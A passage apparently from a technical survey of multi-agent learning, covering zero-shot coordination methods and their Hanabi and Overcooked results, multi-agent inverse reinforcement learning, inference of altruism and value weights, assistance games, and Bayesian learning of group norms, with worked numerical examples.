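| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained through self-play settle on action 1 or action 2, and agents from different runs score 0 on average when paired. Against a partner that chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 are each worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = ⅓, while action 3 is worth 1. Agents that keep choosing at random for long enough during training therefore learn to prefer action 3, which works with any partner.

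The next table compares the Hanabi scores of two-player teams. In the 2020 experiments, partners could also have different network designs, which made cross-play harder.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task, 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4, 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Independent PPO, entropy setting 0.01, 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
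| Independent PPO, entropy setting 0.05, 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

With four players, raising the setting from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10, while the self-play score barely changed. A developer who chose the setting by its self-play score would have picked the incompatible agents.

The approach failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents learned almost nothing useful. It would also fail in the lever game. With a random partner, a 1.0 lever is worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09, so agents that stay random learn to prefer the nine 1.0 levers, on which strangers rarely match.

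### Practising with varied partners

Another approach is to prepare the agent for partners with different habits. In Fictitious Co-Play, designers train a population of self-play agents and save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so that the pool includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. They then train a final agent to work with the whole pool. They don't need anyone else to use the same method, but they must assume that the pool resembles the partners the agent will meet.

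That assumption can fail badly. In Kang and colleagues' task with four goals, Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score only from 77 to 236, and three other methods that vary the partners scored between 128 and 146. Kang and colleagues got 957 by penalising practice partners for entering particular states, which forced the partners to find different solutions. The agents in that test had all trained by the same method, so the score doesn't measure how well they would work with agents trained by other methods.

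A larger pool of training partners also makes learning harder. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number and then learns the answer. There are 24 one-to-one codes, and Bob could work out Alice's from a few rounds. But as the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained on all of them tended to learn a fixed compromise instead of learning to adapt. Ni and colleagues did better by training a specialist for each group of similar partners and choosing among the specialists during play.

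*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes a similar approach but also allows for a partner that changes strategy halfway through. Its agent keeps a running estimate of which type of partner it has, based on how well each type predicts the partner's latest action. Both methods are closer to ad hoc teamwork than to the original zero-shot problem.

### New layouts and hidden partners

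Varying the environment can help too, even when an agent practises only with itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, placed two agents on a grid where they scored by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents can settle on a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Fictitious Co-Play can teach the more flexible rule "go up if the other goes down", but agents trained that way failed when the squares moved.

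Jha and colleagues instead moved the squares and the starting positions in every episode. On a layout not used in training, their agents scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. A likely reason is that a rule like "red goes up" is useless when the squares may be to the left and right. The agents need rules that refer to the current situation, and agents trained separately are more likely to learn the same rules of this kind.

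Training in varied environments doesn't always prepare agents for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a foraging task in which both agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained with themselves on many layouts coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied partners on varied layouts. Moving the goals doesn't determine which one to choose, so agents can still form handshakes.

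Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents in Overcooked, the video game most of this research uses, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agents had never trained on the standard kitchens, yet they outscored agents trained on each one separately. When 73 people played with the agents in two of those kitchens, the agents scored higher than those from five competing methods, and participants rated them the most adaptable. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts what will happen next, including what its partner will do, and performance fell clearly when they removed it. The new kitchens had the same rules as the old ones, so the results show generalisation only within the game, not to a new kind of work.

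Real robots also lose sight of each other. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do. With 12 unfamiliar partners, their method had an average score of 249.0 in an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the next best method. In another layout, the averages were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

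Sometimes agents need a way to choose between equal options during the encounter. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play prevents habits such as always picking green, but leaves the agents with a one-in-five chance of matching. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner was directing its attention and gave them seven steps to converge on a card before choosing. This method had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two harder tasks. It works only if both designers build agents that reveal their attention in a form the other agent can read.

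### Would developers agree on one method?

Other-Play and off-belief learning assume that independent developers will use the same training method. In 2020, Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule developers such as car makers should agree on. Even if the firms agreed, each would write its own code, but most tests of zero-shot coordination compare several runs of one program.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They used 176 policies trained with Other-Play to play Yokai, eight from each of 22 implementations. The implementations differed in details on which two engineers might easily disagree, such as the number of network layers or the schedule for slowing down learning. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 with their own training partners, and compared the other 11.

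| Partners come from | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different runs of the same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Differences in the code therefore did little or no harm, though the intervals allow a gap of a few tenths of a point. The study covers one game, one base algorithm (independent PPO) and one coordination method. One team produced all 22 versions, so the test could not show what happens when two firms interpret Other-Play differently.

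Changing the agents' rewards can harm coordination far more. In the off-belief experiments, Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 in Hanabi with one another, but only 4.05 with an agent whose Other-Play training had included an extra reward for hinting by colour early on. Agents trained by two good methods can also coordinate poorly with each other. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 14.46 with an ordinary Other-Play agent, well below what either kind scored with its own kind.

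Developers would also need the same description of the task. Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Cui and colleagues note that finding them is computationally hard. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops the assumption that both sides know exactly the same game, and includes a lever game in which the players see different payoffs. Suppose two designers each measure the payoffs of the ten levers with an error of about a thousandth. No two levers look equal, so the measured game has no symmetries and Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. Each agent pulls the lever its own designer measured as best, and they match about one time in nine.

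The premise is weakest for language-model agents. Their developers compete and keep much of their training secret, and Gemini and GPT already interpret the light in the cat-and-dog game in opposite ways. The experiments in this section used much smaller networks trained for particular games, so their results are only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

An agreement on a training method would itself be a convention, and firms would find it harder to reach than an agreement that their robots will keep right. A shared method would be most useful in unforeseen situations that no rule covers. An agent that learns its partner's habits during the encounter requires less of other developers, but it needs a few rounds to learn them, and two cars approaching each other at motorway speed have only one.

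## Inferring values from agents that respond to one another

An agent that has learned its partner's habits can predict the partner only in situations like those it has already seen. If it also knew what the partner wanted, it could work out what the partner would do in new situations. Designers also want agents to infer people's reward functions from their behaviour so that nobody has to write those functions down.

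The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, of which there are very many.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. An observer can exclude it by requiring the observed policy to beat the alternatives, but plenty of other candidates remain. Doubling every reward changes nothing. Nor does replacing R with

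R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each state any number you like, s is the current state and s′ is the next one.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in a robot's charging room and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gets an extra reward of 9 for entering the room, −1 for each step it waits there, and −10 for leaving. If it enters, waits one step and leaves, the discounted sum of these extras is 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. They cancel for every possible visit, so the robot's best policy stays the same. An observer therefore can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether its reward function includes a reward for arriving and a penalty for leaving, or ignores the room.

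That ambiguity does not make predictions less accurate. A more serious ambiguity concerns options the agent never takes. If someone always travels by tram, an observer cannot tell from those trips whether they would choose the bus or a taxi during a tram strike.

Observers therefore usually assume that agents choose with some randomness, taking better actions more often. A common form is the rule from off-belief learning, with β in place of 1/T:

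P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)),

where Q is the long-run value of an action and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If a traveller takes the tram 70% of the time, the bus 25% and a taxi 5%, and β is 1, then the tram is worth ln(70/25) ≈ 1.0 more than the bus, and the bus 1.6 more than the taxi. If β is 2, both gaps are half as large. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning builds this kind of randomness into its model, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time.

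### When the observed agents react to one another

Two robots, A and B, always keep left in the plain corridor. They do so by convention, and A would keep right in a building where the other robots did. An observer who studies A alone, and treats B as part of the environment, will find that A earns 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and may wrongly conclude that A values the left.

To avoid this, the observer has to model how the agents choose in response to one another, for example by assuming that they play a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little an observer can learn under this assumption. In their example, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, and the observer sees both hunt stag every time. The observer can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. A hunter's reward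 when the partner hunts hare could be anything, because that never happened. The table gives one hunter's rewards in the true game and in two others that fit the same observations.

| | True game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the partner hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only this hunter hunts stag | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

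If the partner switched to hare, the hunter's best reply in the true game would be to switch too, earning 1 instead of 0. Under either alternative, the best reply would be to keep hunting stag. An assistant that had learned one of the alternatives would give this hunter bad advice as soon as the partner switched.

Bounded rationality gives the observer more to work with. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent chooses by the random rule above, given the others' random choices, so every action happens sometimes. Freihaut and Ramponi consider one hunter who chooses stag 78% of the time and another, less erratic, who chooses it 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. If the hunters have the same rewards and the observer knows how randomly each one chooses, the two frequencies give

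0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14,

so x is about 3 and y about 1, as in the true game. The four rewards themselves remain unknown. If the hunters were equally erratic and chose stag equally often, the two equations would be the same and even x and y would be out of reach.

This model has a single equilibrium only if the agents are erratic enough. Freihaut and Ramponi also favour it because they take it to have only one, which would save the observer from working out which equilibrium the agents are playing. In the plain corridor, where both robots keep left with probability p, the equilibrium condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))). At β = 1 the only solution is ½. At β = 4 the solutions are ½, about 0.98 and about 0.02. Fairly reliable robots can therefore still settle on either wall, and an observer who knows their rewards perfectly can't tell which.

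### Altruism or patience?

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the ward robots' choice between driving slowly (cooperating) and driving fast (defecting). The payoffs are again 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone, but defecting alone now earns 5.

Suppose an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of a, and the partner will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3a to the agent, and defecting is worth 5 + 0a. The agent cooperates if 3 + 3a ≥ 5, or a ≥ ⅔.

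Now take a selfish agent, with a = 0, that plays the game over and over against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ,

which means γ ≥ ½.

A record of a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation fits both an altruist with a = 0.7 that ignores the future and a selfish agent with γ = 0.6. It also fits mixtures in which neither trait alone would be enough to sustain cooperation, such as a = 0.16 with γ = 0.4. A rule against defecting would produce the same record, though inferring shared rules is a separate problem. Another thousand rounds of cooperation would not distinguish these explanations, but observing the agents in different circumstances could.

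| Further observation | Altruist, a = 0.7 | Selfish and patient, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A single encounter with a cooperative stranger | Cooperates | Defects |
| The chance of another round falls to 30% | Cooperates | Defects |
| The partner defects once | Keeps cooperating | Defects from then on |

The altruist keeps cooperating in the last row because, against a defector, cooperating is worth 5a to it and defecting is worth 1 + a, so cooperating is worth more whenever a is above ¼. But this is the least reliable of the three tests, because an altruist that stops caring about others who cheat would also start defecting and would look like the patient agent. The single encounter gives clearer evidence, provided the agent believes that nobody will hear about it.

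### Methods for several agents

Natarajan and colleagues first extended inverse reinforcement learning to several agents in 2010, but they assumed one central controller for all of them, which removes the strategic part of the problem. Later methods covered zero-sum games and then some general-sum ones. Lin, Adams and Beling's *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) recovered rewards from a simulated ball game under several assumptions about how the players chose their actions, then tested agents with the different rewards against each other. In some match-ups, the learned rewards left both sides unable to score.

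These early methods suited small problems whose rules the observer knew. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions. They assume that the agents take turns revising their actions, each by the random rule above with the others' actions held fixed, until the long-run frequencies settle. For each agent, they then train two programs against each other. An imitator tries to behave like the recorded experts, and a judge tries to tell the two apart. The judge estimates the probability that an action came from an expert as

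D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where q is the probability that the imitator would take that action and f is a score that the judge learns. The score has two parts, a reward estimate and a term of the form γh(s′) − h(s). The second part is there to absorb the kind of ambiguity that the charging room illustrates, so that it doesn't contaminate the reward estimate.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true rewards they knew, using 200 recorded episodes per task. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, the imitators scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts, −52.8 for an earlier imitation method and −391.3 for random movement. In a competitive task, one agent tried to reach a target while another tried to block it. The imitator of the first agent did as well as the expert (−6.79 against −6.80), yet the correlation between its learned reward and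 the true one was only 0.72, and for the blocker it was 0.67. These correlations leave about half of the variation unexplained, so near-perfect imitation is poor evidence that a method has found the agents' values.

Theorists have since asked which rewards equilibrium data can identify. The basic obstacle is that a reward depends on everyone's actions, while each agent's policy covers only its own. Additional assumptions can remove this obstacle. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a zero-sum game with known randomness, the data determine the reward up to a constant if it is the sum of two parts, each depending on one player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also treats zero-sum games. It recovers the whole set of rewards that fit the data and gives conditions under which only one fits.

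Other work aims for less than recovering the true rewards. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour, looks for one set of rewards that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, but this need not be the true set. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward under which an agent would respond to others as it does now. Even such a reward can be impossible to find when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

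### Watching the same agent in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, agent i in a group of n acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is its own "intrinsic" reward and the sum runs over the other members. The weight λᵢ plays the same part as a in the prisoner's dilemma. It is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for one that wants others to do badly.

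Observing an agent in a single group is rarely enough to separate its own preferences from its altruism. If a chef cooks with a colleague who loves cooking, the chef may enjoy cooking or may be helping the colleague. If the same chef works with someone who cares only about delivering meals, an altruistic chef will tend to switch to deliveries. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two groups is enough to recover each agent's altruism level λᵢ exactly and its own reward function rᵢ up to a constant, as long as the groups change the agents' circumstances in sufficiently different ways.

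The experimenters tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The first chef was rewarded for deliveries, the second for both deliveries and cooking, and the third for cooking. The methods received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair of chefs or divided among the three pairs. The experimenters then replaced one chef with an AI partner, set it to various levels of altruism, and measured how far the other chef's welfare differed from what a partner with the true rewards would have achieved. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

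| Method and data | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in partner's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With rewards from the earlier method, raising the AI partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. This makes sense because an agent that is wrong about what its partner wants will pursue the wrong goal harder the more weight it gives to the partner.

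All the chefs were programs that followed the model's assumptions. They knew one another's rewards and cared equally about every colleague, whereas most people are kinder to some colleagues than to others. Changing partners also wouldn't reveal whether the agent in the prisoner's dilemma example is selfish, because a patient, selfish agent cooperates with every partner that would retaliate. The model can represent retaliation only if the state records past defections, and it assumes that all the agents have the same known discount factor.

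### Learning how agents weigh several values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's reward as a weighted sum of named values such as comfort or sustainability. Their system first learns what each value means in the setting by comparing pairs of recorded behaviours, then infers each agent's weights from how the agent acts.

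In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the motorway, and so takes the motorway. Any driver whose weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times the weight on sustainability would make the same choice. The choice therefore narrows the weights to a range, and only choices between other routes can narrow it further.

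In a simulated fire, the agents weighed professionalism against saving as many lives as possible, and the method recovered their weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated (0.401, 0.601) for an agent with weights of (0.4, 0.6). It did less well on a road network based on Shanghai's, where the agents weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For one agent with true weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67), it estimated (0.148, 0.405, 0.447), though the learned policy still matched the agent's routes perfectly.

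Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so a preference for one looks like a preference for the other. The drivers also always took their best route, whereas the firefighters chose with some randomness, which reveals how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. The wrong weights would do no harm as long as fast roads also saved fuel. If a new motorway were fast but used more fuel, a navigation assistant with the learned weights might avoid it for a driver who doesn't care about fuel.

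The method was tested under favourable conditions. It received the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of their journeys, and 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons per value, each with an exact measure of how much better one behaviour was than the other. The agents also acted alone, so the results don't show whether the method would work on drivers who choose routes to avoid one another.

### When the person is trying to teach

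The observed agents discussed so far act as if nobody were watching, but a person who wants help from a robot has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modelled this situation as an assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the main results: under the best pair of policies, the person may actively teach and the robot actively learn, and a person who acts as if alone can leave both worse off.

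Suppose a person cooks tonight while a robot watches, and the robot then cooks ten dinners. The person either loves hot food or dislikes it, and the robot considers both equally likely. The table gives the value of each meal.

| | Person loves hot food | Person dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight: stew | 2 | 2 |
| Tonight: curry | 1.8 | 0 |
| Each later dinner: hot | 3 | 0 |
| Each later dinner: mild | 1 | 3 |

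An expert demonstrator cooks the best meal for tonight, which is stew for both kinds of person. The robot learns nothing about the person's preference from this, so it cooks mild dinners, which are worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for hot ones. A person who loves hot food then gets 2 from the stew and 1 from each of ten mild dinners, for a total of 2 + 10 × 1 = 12. If that person cooks the slightly worse curry instead, the robot can infer the preference and cook hot dinners, which raises the total to 1.8 + 10 × 3 = 31.8.

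The robot also has to know that it is being taught. It can then learn from the person making stew too, because someone who loved spicy food would have made curry. But if the robot assumes it is being taught when the person is only making dinner, it will become certain of something false. Teacher and learner need a shared understanding of what the actions mean, like the two players of the cat-and-dog game.

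Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to consider what the person would do under every possible reward function. With two actions and ten possible reward functions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign an action to each reward function for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids this exponential growth and doesn't need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the person acted in ways that taught the robot, the robot interpreted the actions as teaching, and the person got more reward as a result. The game has only one person, so the results don't show what a robot should do when several people want different things.

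### Is it enough to watch for long enough?

Much of this work encourages the hope that we can learn agents' values by observing them for long enough. The argument for this needs four premises.

1. The agents' values stay the same, both during the observation and afterwards.
2. The observer knows how the agents turn values into choices, including their mistakes and what they expect of one another.
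3. Agents with different values would sooner or later behave differently in the situations the observer sees.
4. The observer can collect enough data to detect the difference.

Premise 1 is reasonable for a delivery robot with fixed software but doubtful for people and for language-model agents that get new instructions with every job. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a driver might put efficiency first on most roads but sustainability first in crowded districts. If the observer doesn't know that the weights change, a longer record only gives a more precise average of the two sets of values.

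No amount of data can establish premise 2, because an agent that always picks the best action under one reward function behaves exactly like an agent that always picks the worst action under the opposite function. Nobody would seriously describe a person in the second way, but milder forms of this ambiguity are common. For example, a chess player who loses to a child may be a weak player or may have lost on purpose to be kind. Observing agents can also change how they behave. If a courier firm's record will decide its next contract, the firm has a reason to cooperate while that record is being kept.

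The thousand rounds of cooperation show that Premise 3 is false in general. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out what kind of variation an observer needs to infer payoffs. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a market when its rival is present and 0 when it is absent, and the rival is present half the time. The firm's average is 5, the same as if it earned 5 whether or not the rival was there. If the rival starts to appear 80% of the time, the average rises to 8 in the first case and stays at 5 in the second, so the observer can tell them apart.

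The observer must also see changes in how actions affect the future, because a firm may enter a market for today's profit or for a better position tomorrow. Neither kind of change can replace the other. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer needs at least two different sets of rules for how the market develops, and at least

(MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up,

different policies by the rivals, where M is the number of market states and B is the number of combinations of rivals' actions. With two states and one rival that is either in or out, that makes three policies. With ten states and three such rivals, B is 8 and the observer needs nine.

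Premise 4 can fail even when rival policies differ, because they may differ too little. Policies of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three, but they are almost the same. Liu and Lin show that if the policies vary a tenth as much, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data. If a payoff depends on two rivals jointly, the same reduction in variation means the observer needs about ten thousand times as much.

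Records of American and Southwest Airlines on 241 US routes illustrate the problem. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the cases, so the data contain little about how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the margin to the width of that range would take roughly 35 times as much data of the same kind.

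An observer that takes part in the game can create some of the missing variety. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner, such as a car meeting a pedestrian, that estimates the other's reward while adjusting its own policy, without assuming that their goals match or conflict. Unlike a passive observer, the learner can try different policies and see how the other responds to each. But some experiments can lower the learner's own total reward. A player who defects to find out whether a cooperative partner is an altruist gets 5 in that round. If the partner never forgives, the player then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

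## Learning the norms of a group

A method that infers preferences can mistake a rule for a personal preference. Suppose a delivery robot arrives on a campus and sees that people never cross the lawn, although that is the shortest way to the library. They may each dislike walking on grass, or they may be obeying a rule. If they just dislike walking on grass, nobody will mind the robot driving across, but if there is a rule, it probably applies to the robot too, and somebody will object.

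Rules and preferences also generalise differently. The robot can infer little about Ben from Ana's dislike of grass, but a rule that applies to Ana probably applies to Ben and to newcomers too. It can therefore learn rules by pooling observations of many people, even if it sees each of them only once. However, a rule learned on one campus may not hold on the next, whereas Ana will still dislike grass there.

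Suppose the robot gives the rule a probability of 0.1 before it sees anyone. A person avoids the lawn with probability 0.9 if there is a rule and 0.5 if there isn't, so each person who avoids it multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds start at 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 and rise to 0.11 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 2.1 after five independent people have avoided the lawn, which is a probability of 2.1/3.1 ≈ 0.68.

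The observations must be independent, and five friends walking together are closer to one observation than to five. The calculation also leaves out causes that affect everybody, such as a waterlogged lawn. The evidence is stronger when obeying is inconvenient. If only one latecomer in ten would run round the lawn without a rule, seeing a single latecomer do so multiplies the odds that a rule exists by nine.

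The table shows how a sixth person would change the figure of 0.68. It assumes that bystanders object to half of all crossings if there is a rule, and to 1% if there isn't.

| What the sixth person does | Chance if there is a rule | Chance if there is none | New probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the lawn | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Crosses, with nobody around to react | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
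| Crosses, and bystanders ignore it | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.17 |
| Crosses, and a bystander objects | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

Someone crossing the lawn while bystanders ignore it is the best evidence against a rule to keep off. If someone complains, the crossing supports the rule about as strongly as four more people avoiding the lawn would. A person who checks that nobody is watching before crossing probably knows of a rule.

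### Agents that assume the rules are shared

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that try to work out the norms of their group. Each agent assumes that the others follow a common set of norms while pursuing their own interests.

Their model adds two things to a Markov game: a probability for each candidate norm, and a cost that an agent bears for breaking a norm it believes in. In simplified form, an agent's reward becomes

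R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν),

where P(ν) is the probability that norm ν is in force, C(ν) is the cost of breaking it, and the sum runs over the norms the agent's action would break. If the shortcut is worth 1 to the robot and breaking the rule costs 2, the expected cost at a probability of 0.68 is 1.36, so the robot goes round. At 0.30 the expected cost is 0.6, and it crosses.

The simulated agents gather apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Cleaning the river takes effort and benefits everyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms by combining simple conditions and thresholds. Some were prohibitions, such as not stepping onto apples in another agent's territory. Others were obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

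For each candidate norm, the learner computes the plan an agent would follow if that norm were in force, compares it with what the agents do, and updates the norm's probability as in the lawn example. It treats each norm separately because 68 norms can combine into about 300 billion billion sets.

In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error had needed millions. But it also inferred many norms that didn't exist. A quarter of the way through, it had found 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it had inferred were real. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of those it had inferred were real, which is roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

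Some of the false norms prohibited things that never happened, but for reasons other than a norm. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. They never did, but only because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. The learner also made the opposite error. It gave a real duty to pay the cleaner a probability of only 0.4, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. Watching for longer doesn't fix such errors if the learner can't tell a forbidden action from an unnecessary one, or an agent that has no duty from one that tried to fulfill its duty and failed.

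Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms persist after the agents that follow them die. Six agents had limited lifespans and staggered ages, and each one that died was replaced by a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm. A prohibition on overharvesting apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers could learn a general prohibition from every other agent, while a newcomer to the cleaner's role had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, uncertain agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned the cleaning halfway and left the next newcomer even less cleaning to observe.

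Norms also emerged among three learners that started without any. Each learner tried out norms it thought might hold. For example, one robot might go round the lawn in case crossing it is forbidden. A second robot sees this, raises its estimate that the norm exists and goes round as well, which the first takes as confirmation. Within 300 steps, the agents agreed on several norms without any punishment, though many of these norms served no purpose. This follows from the method, since each agent assumes that the others already know the norms and so mistakes their experiments for knowledge.

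The learner had advantages a real newcomer would lack. It could see everything, its list of 68 candidate norms included the real ones, and its designers had built in a preference for complying.

### A few observations to steer self-play

An agent that only has to fit in with a convention can manage with less. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, start from the weakness of self-play, which produces agents that drive well but perhaps on the wrong side of the road. They add a small amount of imitation to the training objective:

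expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over recorded examples of an action a that a member of the group took in situation s, π(a | s) is the probability that the learner would do the same, and λ sets the weight of imitation. A policy that gives a recorded action a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69λ, and one that gives it 0.01 loses 4.6λ.

In a traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, the agents developed two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. With a method that combined self-play with just 20 recorded actions, two from each driver, a learner adopted the group's side of the road. It learned to drive through self-play, so it needed the examples only to choose between the two conventions. Imitation alone failed with so few examples because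 they didn't cover most of the situations a driver meets.

A language task shows the same division of labour. A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, which needed to learn only three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn how to move.

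The examples can even lead an agent to a better convention than it would find by itself. In a stag hunt on a grid, two agents each earned 5 if they reached the stag together and nothing if they reached it alone. A plant gave a safe reward of 1. Ordinary self-play never produced agents that hunted together, but a learner given a moderate number of examples of joint hunting often joined the hunt.

The method needs so few observations because it relies on the group already being in equilibrium. A norm against crossing the lawn is harder to learn this way. If the simulation leaves out the people who object, crossing always benefits the agent, so self-play trains it to take the shortcut while the examples train it not to. The designer would have to know about the sanctions and add them to the simulation.

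### What pointless rules reveal

A rule is worth relying on only if the group enforces it, and a newcomer can't tell from the rule itself whether the group does. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that apparently pointless rules help newcomers judge this. They call a rule "important" if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. They stress that silly rules can matter a lot to the people who follow them.

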